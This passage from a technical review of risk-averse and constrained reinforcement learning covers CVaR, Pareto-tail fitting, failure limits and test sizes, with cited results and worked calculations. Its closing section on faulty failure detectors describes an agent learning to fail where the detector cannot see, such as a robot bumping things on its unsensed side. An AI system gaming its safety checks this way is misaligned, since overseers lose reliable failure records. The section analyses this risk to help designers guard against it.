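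The second approach trains a critic to predict many quantiles of the future cost for each state and action. To learn the 95% quantile, the critic raises its estimate by 0.95 times a small amount whenever an observed cost is higher, and lowers it by 0.05 times that amount whenever the cost is lower. These changes balance when 5% of costs are above the estimate. Averaging the highest quantiles gives the CVaR, and the agent chooses actions with a high predicted reward and a low predicted CVaR. The critic can learn from stored steps as well as from complete new episodes.

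However, a CVaR calculated separately for each state can underestimate the risk of the whole policy. Suppose half of all episodes start on an easy road and always cost 0, while the other half start on a hard road and always cost 40. The CVaRs for the two starting states are 0 and 40, and their average of 20 is within a limit of 25. But the worst 5% of all episodes cost 40, so the policy exceeds the limit. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) gives this underestimate as the likely reason a version of WCSAC with a learned cost distribution earned the highest rewards on four navigation tasks but exceeded its cost limits.

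The 2024 paper's own method searches for the right t in an outer problem and trains a policy for each t in an inner one, much as Xia and Yu fix a guess for the mean. Like Canary, it adds the accumulated cost to the state. The method provably converges to the best policy with finitely many states and actions. In the experiments, it earned more than every other method that met the limits. To keep the comparison fair, however, the experiments omitted the accumulated cost from the agent's inputs, so they didn't test the setting that the proof covers.

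### Limiting the worst moments

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to single time steps and treats t as another number to learn. For a fixed t and penalty weight, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, so any standard algorithm can solve it. The method then adjusts both and trains again. In tests on robots with a speed limit, t settled at the matching upper quantile of the robot's speed, as the formula predicts.

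They compared their method with unconstrained PPO on four simple navigation tasks:

| Task | PPO: cost | PPO: reward | Lee and colleagues: cost | Lee and colleagues: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing buttons | 150.8 | 24.3 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Circling | 206.7 | 60.2 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Reaching goals | 45.1 | 21.9 | 0 | 13.6 |
| Pushing a box | 38.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.4 |

The violations disappeared, but the agent earned only about a tenth of PPO's reward on the button task. Each figure is an average over the last ten evaluation episodes, too few to reveal a rare failure. A policy that broke the rules in 5% of episodes would have a 60% chance of completing ten without a violation.

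A limit on the worst time steps also doesn't limit the worst episodes. Suppose one policy is unsafe for 10 of the 1,000 steps in every episode, and another is unsafe for 200 steps in one episode out of 20 and for none in the rest. Without discounting, both are unsafe for 1% of all steps, so their per-step CVaRs are equal. But the worst 5% of episodes each contain 10 unsafe steps under the first policy and 200 under the second. A per-step limit therefore suits immediate dangers, such as excessive speed, better than damage that accumulates.

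### When caution stops the agent from learning

An agent that avoids every action with an uncertain cost may never learn that some of them are safe. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small maze. A short path usually costs 2, but costs 20 when a hidden guard is present. A long path always costs 4. The cost limit is 5, and the tail level is 5%.

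With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path has an average cost of 4.7, which satisfies the limit when it applies to average cost. The path's CVaR is 20, which exceeds the limit when it applies to CVaR, so the agent should then take the long path. WCSAC often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the long path's cost and then exploring that path too little to correct the estimate.

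Their method, optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC), trains several critics and uses their disagreement as a measure of ignorance. When it collects data, it shifts each action towards options whose reward could plausibly be high and whose CVaR could plausibly be low. It updates the final policy in the same way as WCSAC, without this optimism. The table shows how many of ten training runs found the long path:

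| Chance of a guard | Limit on average cost | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 3 | 8 |

McCarthy and colleagues also report that ORAC learned faster, but they counted each failed run as 500,000 steps. At a 15% guard probability, WCSAC averaged 308,000 steps and ORAC 230,000, but WCSAC's average included four failures. Its successful runs averaged about 180,000 steps, so ORAC was more reliable at that setting but not faster.

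Optimism made less difference in larger tasks. In a navigation task with a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes, ORAC averaged 10.0 on those episodes with a reward of 32.8, and WCSAC averaged 10.6 with a reward of 32.1. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. The CVaR constraint made a much larger difference. An agent that limited only the average cost had a worst-quarter average of 31.0 and a reward of 35.1, so controlling the tail lowered the reward by only 2 or 3 points.

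In a building-energy simulation, the agent had to keep rooms comfortable through random power cuts. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes was 703 for ORAC and 700 for WCSAC, both under the limit of 720, compared with 861 for the agent with a limit on average cost. This safety came with a large drop in reward, from −606 to about −1,300 for ORAC and −1,418 for WCSAC.

ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration. It deliberately tries actions whose cost might be low, and some of them will turn out to be dangerous.

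### Tasks where the tail won't come down

Tetteh and Fleming tested an adapted version of ORAC on eight tasks, with a limit of 25 on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. It met the limit in every training run on three of the four walking and running tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. It never met the limit on the four navigation tasks, where the worst tenth of episodes had average costs between 204 and 468.

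They then removed the optimism in one version and replaced CVaR with the average cost in another. Both versions still met the limit in every run on the two running tasks they tried. An ordinary algorithm with a stricter limit on average cost also produced safe policies, but they ran each setting only once. CVaR was therefore sufficient but not necessary on these tasks.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control the tail when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On one running task, all 200 test episodes were safe and earned a high return. On a button-pressing task, only 7% of episodes did both. In a single-run experiment on another navigation task, the average over the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 with one hazard to 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. The reward stayed near 27 up to eight hazards, then fell to 6.8 with sixteen.

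McCarthy and colleagues' success on navigation is consistent with these results because they used shorter episodes, trained for five times as many steps, and measured the worst quarter of episodes, which is a milder test than the worst tenth.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

The rarer the loss, the fewer examples an agent has to learn from. For N independent samples, the variance of an estimated quantile is approximately

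$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{N f^2},$$

where τ is the quantile's level and f is the probability density of the cost there. Far out in the tail, f is tiny, so the estimate is very unreliable.

Extreme value theory offers a way to use the more plentiful, moderately bad episodes. For a wide class of distributions, the excess above a high threshold u approaches a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(C-u > x \mid C > u) \approx \Big(1 + \frac{\xi x}{s}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

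The parameter s sets the scale of the tail, and ξ sets its shape. A larger ξ makes extreme losses more common, and as ξ approaches zero the tail becomes exponential. The agent estimates both parameters from episodes whose losses exceed u, then extends the fitted curve to losses it has rarely or never seen.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes have a cost above 20. Only one episode is in the worst 0.1%, but all 100 are used to fit the curve. If the fit gives s = 5 and ξ = 0.5, the VaR at the 0.1% level is 110 and the CVaR is 210. If ξ is close to zero, they are about 43 and 48. A modest error in ξ can therefore change the estimated severity by a factor of four.

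The theorem doesn't cover every failure. If each crash costs exactly 100, the costs above a threshold of 20 are all the same, and no smooth curve describes them. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are only slightly higher than ordinary ones.

### EVAC and its successors

Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*. Their agent, EVAC, learns quantiles of the return but replaces the worst 4% with a Pareto tail, whose two parameters depend on the state and action. It then chooses actions with the best CVaR.

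In the tests, each step of risky behaviour, such as running too fast or entering a marked zone, had a 5% chance of a large penalty, or 3% in one task. These percentages describe the hazards and aren't failure limits. The table shows the percentage of time spent in the risky region, averaged over five trained agents. The three baselines learn quantiles without a Pareto tail.

| Task | Penalty rate | EVAC | RAAC-DDPG | RAAC-TD3 | D-SAC |
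|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged cheetah | 5% | 2.9 | 16.6 | 41.3 | 27.4 |
| One-legged hopper | 5% | 3.7 | 56.2 | 11.1 | 50.5 |
| Two-legged walker | 5% | 3.0 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 20.2 |
| Navigation, one large hazard | 5% | 0.0 | 18.3 | 12.1 | 10.9 |
| Navigation, several small hazards | 3% | 2.6 | 20.2 | 22.3 | 12.9 |

EVAC spent the least time at risk in every task. It earned nearly as much as the best baseline on the cheetah task, but on the walker task it earned only 173, compared with 588 for D-SAC.

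Each risky step carried only a small chance of a penalty, but an agent that spent 41% of a 1,000-step episode at risk would receive about 20 penalties. The results therefore don't show how EVAC performs when a disaster happens once in thousands of episodes. They also depend on where the Pareto tail begins. When the tail replaced the worst 10% of returns instead of the worst 4%, the cheetah's time at risk rose from 2.9% to 35.2%.

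Avoiding the risky region doesn't always improve the tail of the return either. In another cheetah test, where every step in the risky region brought a penalty of random size, EVAC spent the least time there but had the worst CVaR of the four agents.

Somavaji NS and colleagues also argue mathematically that the Pareto tail makes quantile estimates much less noisy. For the 99% quantile with a tail that starts at 96%, their formulas imply a 97% reduction in variance. But their comparison, which Gao and colleagues also make, gives both estimates the same number of samples, although only 4% of samples fall in the tail. Correcting for this leaves a reduction of about 24%, which comes from assuming that the start of the tail is known exactly. The real advantage of a Pareto curve is that it describes the whole tail with two numbers, which these formulas don't measure.

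Gao and colleagues use the Pareto tail in a cost constraint. Their method adds a high quantile of the excess to the average cost and keeps the sum below a budget. To get more extreme examples, it reuses episodes from earlier policies and replays the extreme ones more often. Ten samples were enough to fit a useful tail in one task, but another required more than 20. They report "zero constraint violations" after early training, but their learning curves show average costs, so individual episodes may still have exceeded the budget. The constraint also applies to a quantile rather than CVaR, so it doesn't limit how high costs can be beyond that quantile.

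In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) used the Pareto tail to estimate CVaR itself and trained a neural network on that estimate. They tested the method on hedging, where a trader offsets the risk of a financial contract by buying and selling other assets. Under normal conditions, the policy behaved much like one trained on the ordinary sample CVaR. In extreme market scenarios, it lost less at every training sample size they tried.

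### Treating ignorance as risk

A robot that learns in the real world has to avoid crashes before it has seen many of them. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale rally car to drive fast off-road. Their method separately trains several critics to predict a full distribution of returns, then combines their predictions into one distribution. The car maximises the average of the worst returns in the combined distribution.

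Suppose a drive returns 20 normally and −80 after a crash. Four critics predict no crash, and a fifth, trained on the same data, predicts a 50% chance of one. Combining their predictions with equal weight gives a distribution with a 10% chance of a crash. Its average return is 10, which looks acceptable, but the average of its worst tenth (its CVaR) is −80. Averaging the five critics' separate CVaRs would give 0. Combining the distributions first therefore gives more weight to a single critic's prediction of a crash, and critics tend to disagree most where data are scarce.

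The second safeguard is a speed limit that the car adjusts as it learns. The limit starts low and rises only while the predicted worst outcomes at higher speeds are good enough.

On a real figure-of-eight course, the car had two failures during training, against four with an earlier method. None of its failures happened above 2 metres per second, compared with two for the earlier method. It also ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second against 2.92. These counts are too small to establish a failure rate. The simulations, with five training runs per method, provide stronger evidence:

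| Method | Flat ground: failures | Flat ground: speed (m/s) | Bumpy ground: failures | Bumpy ground: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 287 | 5.9 | 363 | 4.2 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.8 | 100 | 4.6 |
| RACER without its treatment of ignorance | 122 | 6.1 | 165 | 4.6 |
| RACER without the adaptive speed limit | 108 | 6.9 | 152 | 4.7 |

Both safeguards reduced failures, and neither made the car much slower. But RACER puts CVaR in the objective and sets no limit on it, so a high enough reward for speed can still outweigh the risk. It also needs a range of actions that the designer knows are safe, such as driving slowly. Stachowicz and Levine say RACER doesn't provide the true safety constraint that a full-size autonomous car would need.

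### Failures missing from both the data and the model

No tail method can account for a failure that appears in neither its data nor its model of the environment. If a failure happens on average once in 10,000 episodes and the agent trains for 5,000, it has a 61% chance of never encountering one. In that case, the sample CVaR does not reflect the failure at any tail level.

A Pareto curve fitted to past losses can be used to estimate larger losses of the same kind, but not losses from a cause missing from the data. If a delivery robot's worst recorded trips were all due to heavy traffic, the curve may predict delays from even worse traffic, but it can't predict a battery fire. EVAC fits its curve to the critic's predictions, so if no penalty occurred during the critic's training, the fitted tail won't include one.

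Disagreement between critics can help an agent avoid unfamiliar situations without knowing what might go wrong in them. But it doesn't help predict a burst tyre on a road the car has driven safely a thousand times, because all the critics will rate the road as safe.

The missing failure therefore has to come from outside the data. For Löhr and colleagues' cautious agent, it came from a set of plausible models that included crashes. A designer can also add the failure to a simulator and make it happen more often than in reality. If it happens 100 times as often, the agent has to give each simulated failure a hundredth of its normal weight, and the resulting CVaR is only as accurate as the designer's estimate of the real frequency.

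## What does a failure limit of 5% or 3.5% mean, and how is one chosen?

A failure limit of 5% means little without the length of time it covers. A drone that fails in 5% of its ten-second flights will probably fail within two and a half minutes of flying, while a machine that fails in 5% of ten-year lifetimes is very reliable. Papers also use the same percentages for quantities that aren't failure probabilities.

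Experimenters mostly choose round failure limits such as 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%, and pairing 5% with 3.5% isn't standard. A figure like 3.5% makes most sense as a stricter training target for a policy that has to meet a 5% limit.

### Four meanings of 5%

| Quantity | What 5% means | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Failure limit | At most 5 episodes in 100 may contain a failure | Episodes |
| Hazard rate | Each exposure to a hazard causes harm 5% of the time | Risky steps or visits |
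| Tail level of CVaR | The measure averages the costs of the worst 5% of episodes | Episodes, failed or not |
| Error rate of a test | A policy that breaks the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing | Repetitions of the test |

The driving task from Löhr and colleagues shows how easily these get mixed up. Each visit to a hazardous cell causes a crash with probability 10%, and the agent's CVaR has a tail level of 10%. Neither number is the failure probability of the direct route, which is about 27% because the route crosses three hazardous cells (1 − 0.9³). (EVAC's 5% penalty rate was also a hazard rate.)

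In one experiment in *ACReL* (2021), the environment replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one 5% of the time, and the tail levels are 4% and 1%. The best behaviour is the same at both levels, but one of the algorithms compared found it only at 4%. A stricter tail level can therefore make learning harder without changing the best behaviour.

Papers also define the CVaR level α in two ways, which adds to the confusion. Pérez Mendoza and Godin define CVaR at level α as the average over the worst 100(1 − α)% of losses, so their 95% level is a 5% tail. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) uses the same convention and recommends "very high levels" of α for catastrophic risk. In the other convention, α is the size of the tail, so the same advice would call for very low levels.

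Guarantees about learning have their own error rate. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the average cost return, and proves that every policy the agent runs during learning meets that limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With δ = 2.5%, there is up to a 5% chance that at least one of those policies breaks the limit. That 5% does not measure how often an episode goes wrong.

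### From one episode to a lifetime

If episodes are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n episodes is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| Failure probability per episode | After 20 episodes | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | Almost certain |
| 3.5% | 51% | 97.2% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9.5% | 63% |

Tightening the limit from 5% to 3.5% cuts the average number of failures by 30%, but a robot that makes 100 trips will almost certainly fail at least once under either limit.

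The length of an episode matters just as much. Mestres and colleagues allow their drone to fail in 5% of ten-second flights. A drone at that limit would have about 18 failed flights in every hour of flying. Their definition of failure includes near misses as well as collisions.

A designer who starts from a lifetime limit, q, can turn the formula around to get the limit for one episode:

$$\varepsilon = 1 - (1-q)^{1/n}.$$

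| Episodes in a lifetime | Limit per episode for a 5% lifetime limit | For a 3.5% lifetime limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.256% | 0.178% |
| 100 | 0.051% | 0.036% |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 0.0036% |

Dividing the lifetime limit by the number of episodes gives nearly the same answer. It is also safe when episodes aren't independent, for the same reason that dividing a limit across time steps is safe.

Real failures often come in clusters because one cause, such as a worn brake or an icy morning, affects many trips. A robot with a 5% failure probability still averages five failures in 100 trips, but it will have more months without a failure than the formula predicts, and some months with far more failures.

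### Limits in research

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used a limit of 3% per 500-step episode. The simulated tasks included pushing a block without toppling it and making a four-legged robot walk without falling. A critic learns to overestimate the chance that an action will lead to failure. At each step, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

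Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower gains in reward. Even with a limit of zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, because the critic's estimates were still poor. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Limit | Length of episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geibel and Wysotzki | Tank level out of range | 1% to 20% | 16 steps |
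| Peng and colleagues | Gap to the car ahead too small | 0.1% or 10% | 4 seconds |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Robot falls, topples a block or gets trapped | 3% | 500 steps |
| *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* | Total cost above a threshold | 2% | Varies by task |
| Mestres and colleagues | Robot leaves its safe region | 5% or 10% | 10 seconds |

Limits like these are convenient in a simulator because a 5% limit allows enough failures for an agent to learn from and an experimenter to count. The limits aren't based on the harm a failure would do outside the simulator.

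### Limits for real catastrophes

Under US and European certification guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. A 5% chance of catastrophe on a one-hour flight would be 50 million times as high, and a 3.5% chance would still be 35 million times as high, so the difference between the two limits hardly matters by this standard.

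The accepted risk in human spaceflight is much higher. For missions of up to 210 days to the International Space Station on commercial spacecraft, NASA required the chance of losing the crew to be at most 1 in 270. That is 0.37% per mission, so a 5% limit would be about 13 times looser and a 3.5% limit about 9 times looser.

Percent-level figures do appear in industrial safety, but for a different quantity. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts rarely used protective functions by their probability of failing when needed. The lowest of its four levels covers probabilities from 1% to 10%, and the highest from 0.001% to 0.01%. An emergency shut-off at the lowest level may fail 5% of the times it is needed, but an accident also requires something else to go wrong first.

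The same reasoning can make a 5% limit acceptable for a learned policy. If the policy gets into trouble on 5% of trips and a separate emergency brake fails to prevent a crash in 1% of those cases, the robot crashes on 0.05% of trips. This calculation doesn't hold if a single fault can disable both. For example, if the policy and the brake rely on the same camera, dirt on the lens could be enough to cause a crash.

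### Choosing the number

The choice of limit depends first on how much harm a failure does. A limit of 5% may be tolerable if failure means that a robot drops a parcel or needs somebody to set it upright. Some failures are too damaging to allow even occasionally. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can damage the hardware beyond repair, and class them among the constraints that must hold at every step.

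For harms that a designer can weigh against reward, the useful information is how much return each extra bit of safety costs. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the Lagrange multiplier as the "price" of violating a constraint. A designer can estimate this price by training policies at several limits. Here is an invented example, in which the return leaves out the damage from failures:

| Failure limit | Best average return | Return given up per failure avoided |
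|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.0 | |
| 5% | 18.0 | 40 |
| 3.5% | 17.1 | 60 |
| 2% | 15.3 | 120 |
| 1% | 12.3 | 300 |

Lowering the limit from 5% to 3.5% loses 0.9 points per episode and prevents 0.015 failures per episode, or 60 points lost for each failure avoided. If a failure does about as much harm as losing 100 points, 3.5% is the best limit in the table. A 2% limit would lose 120 points for each failure avoided, which is more than the harm prevented.

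Few people would put a price like this on an injury, so when a failure could injure someone, the number of uses is a better starting point for choosing the limit. An operator who runs 1,000 trips a year and will accept one failure every ten years needs a limit of 0.01% per trip. A 5% limit would allow about 50 failures a year.

At least one policy also has to be able to meet the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues state this as an assumption of the standard problem, but Geibel and Wysotzki's agent couldn't meet a 5% limit in the harder version of the tank task. If training for safety alone still leaves the failure probability above the limit, the designer has to change the task (by lowering the speed, improving the sensors or adding a human supervisor) or not deploy the robot.

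An agent may also be unable to meet a limit because it has too little data. In Löhr and colleagues' task, the detour around the hazard is completely safe, and the agent has visited each cell of the detour 1,000 times without a crash. The cautious agent still allows for a crash probability of up to 0.19% per cell, which comes to 4.6% over the detour's 25 intermediate cells. An agent that applied a failure limit to this worst-case figure would accept the detour at 5% and reject it at 3.5%. It would need about 1,330 crash-free visits to each cell to accept the detour at 3.5%.

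Training may need its own limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that if the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of the training round, total failures grow more slowly than the amount of training. With one episode per round, a constant limit of 3% allows an average of 300 failures over 10,000 episodes. A limit of 30% divided by √t, which reaches 3% at episode 100 and 0.3% at episode 10,000, allows about 60. The agent still has to meet the limit as it falls, and the early episodes are riskier than under the constant limit.

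### How many episodes does a test need?

After n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A policy whose true failure probability is 5% has a 4.8% chance of getting through 59 episodes without a failure, so 59 clean episodes are just enough to support a rate below 5%. A limit of 3.5% takes 85. Each failure during the test raises the number required:

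| Failures during the test | Episodes needed to support a rate below 5% | Below 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 85 |
| 1 | 93 | 134 |
| 2 | 124 | 178 |

The designer has to fix the length of the test in advance, because extending it after every failure until the result looks good gives an unsafe policy extra chances to pass. Testing many policies also makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass. If 20 policies all have a true failure probability of 5%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will complete 59 episodes without a failure.

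A reported safety rate of 100% also depends on the size of the test. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) trained a controller that plans ahead with a learned model and discards plans that a learned safety function rejects. Unlike the four competing methods, it was safe in every test episode on all six simulated tasks.

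They trained five policies per task and tested each on 200 episodes. If a single policy has no failures in 200 episodes, the upper bound on its failure probability is 1.5%. Pooling all 1,000 results would lower the bound to 0.3%, but every policy faced the same 200 episodes, so the results aren't fully independent.

Kaypak and colleagues also calculated a bound on the chance of leaving the safe region. In one example run, the bound for the next 25 steps (half a second) stayed close to zero, but the bounds for 40 and 50 steps rose whenever the car came near an obstacle. A full episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the bound can't replace testing.

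Testing alone can't provide enough evidence about the failure rates of the rarest catastrophes. Supporting a rate below one in a billion per hour would take about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of components with an analysis of how those failures could occur together. That approach is hard to copy for a neural-network policy because it has no components with separately measured failure rates.

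### Why aim for 3.5% when the limit is 5%?

A policy trained to exactly meet its failure limit will nearly always fail a proper test of that limit. The test is designed to give a policy with a true failure probability of 5% only a 5% chance of passing, and running more episodes doesn't change that. The designer therefore needs a policy that is safer than the limit requires.

How much safer is partly a question of testing costs. This table shows roughly how many episodes give a policy an 80% chance of passing a test of the 5% limit:

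| True failure probability | Test episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1,170 |
| 2% | 250 |
| 1% | 120 |

With 1,170 episodes, a policy that fails 3.5% of the time has about 41 failures on average, and it passes if it has no more than about 46. Targeting 3.5% instead of 2% sacrifices less reward but makes the test more than four times as long. That may be worthwhile in a simulator, where episodes are easy to run, but not on a real robot.

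Shorter tests can be misleading even when the observed failure rate is below the limit. If a policy fails in 14 of 400 episodes, or 3.5%, the usual normal approximation gives an upper bound of almost exactly 5%, but the exact binomial calculation gives 5.4%. By the exact method, an observed rate of 3.5% supports the 5% limit only after about 600 episodes.

A lower target also leaves room for errors in training. A margin of 1.5 percentage points would have covered some, but not all, of the tilted-quantile method's overshoots. Canary already has a large built-in margin, so lowering its target could reduce reward for little benefit.

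Mestres and colleagues suggest tightening the constraint by the largest violation that their theory allows. The resulting guarantee has its own confidence level, which is separate from the failure limit and must cover every update. For 95% confidence over 6,000 updates, the chance of an error at any one update can be at most one in 120,000. If each failed episode counts as 1 and every other episode as 0, their formula then requires more than 100,000 episodes per update to estimate the failure probability to within 1.5 percentage points. The formula is very conservative, but it shows how much harder it is to guarantee safety throughout training than to test one finished policy.

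The margin for estimation error has to be smaller than the limit it is subtracted from. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed model for estimating and regulating risks from AI systems, divides a total limit equally among three kinds of failure and all future time steps, then subtracts a margin from each share for errors in the estimated probabilities. With a total limit of 5% and ten steps, each share is about 0.17%. If the estimates can be wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the target for each share falls to about 0.07%. If they can be wrong by 0.2 points, no target is low enough, and the designer needs better estimates.

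### When conditions change after deployment

A policy's failure probability depends on the mix of conditions it runs in. Suppose a delivery robot fails on 2% of dry trips and 20% of wet ones. If 10% of its test trips are wet, its overall failure probability is 3.8%, which meets a 5% limit. In a month when 40% of trips are wet, the same policy has a failure probability of 9.2%.

Applying the limit separately to dry and wet trips would have exposed the problem before deployment. This requires enough test episodes in each condition and works only for conditions the designer thought to separate.

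Monitoring can catch some of the rest. At a failure probability of 5%, ten or more failures in 100 trips would happen only about 3% of the time, so it would be reasonable to stop and investigate after ten. But if the true probability had risen to 9.2%, there would be ten or more failures in 100 trips only about 44% of the time, so this check would often miss the change. If each failure is a catastrophe, the operator cannot wait for ten and has to watch for more frequent warning signs instead, such as hard braking or near misses.

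### When the failure detector is wrong

Everything so far assumes that every failure is recorded. If a detector catches only 70% of failures, a policy that fails 5% of the time will have a measured failure rate of 3.5%.

Training can make this much worse, because the agent learns from the detector's output and not from the actual failures. Suppose one policy fails in 5% of episodes and the detector catches every failure, while another fails in 20% and the detector catches only 15% of those failures. The second policy's measured rate is 3%, so it meets a 3.5% limit that the first one exceeds. If it also earns more reward, the agent will learn it. This can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, a robot might discover that it can drive faster if it bumps into things on the side where it has no contact sensor.

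The definition of failure can leave a similar gap. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' navigation tasks, the agent loses health for each step it spends in a trap and fails only when its health reaches zero. It can therefore cut briefly through a trap without affecting its failure rate. That definition works if brief visits are harmless, but it is wrong for a designer who wants the agent to avoid traps altogether.

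A stricter limit doesn't fix a faulty detector, and it may push the agent further towards failures that go unrecorded. A better check is to review a random sample of the episodes recorded as safe, using a method not used in training, such as a human watching video. If the recorded failure rate is exactly 3.5% and the true rate must not exceed 5%, hidden failures can make up at most about 1.55% of the episodes recorded as safe. To show this with 95% confidence, the reviewers would have to examine 192 of those episodes and find no failures.
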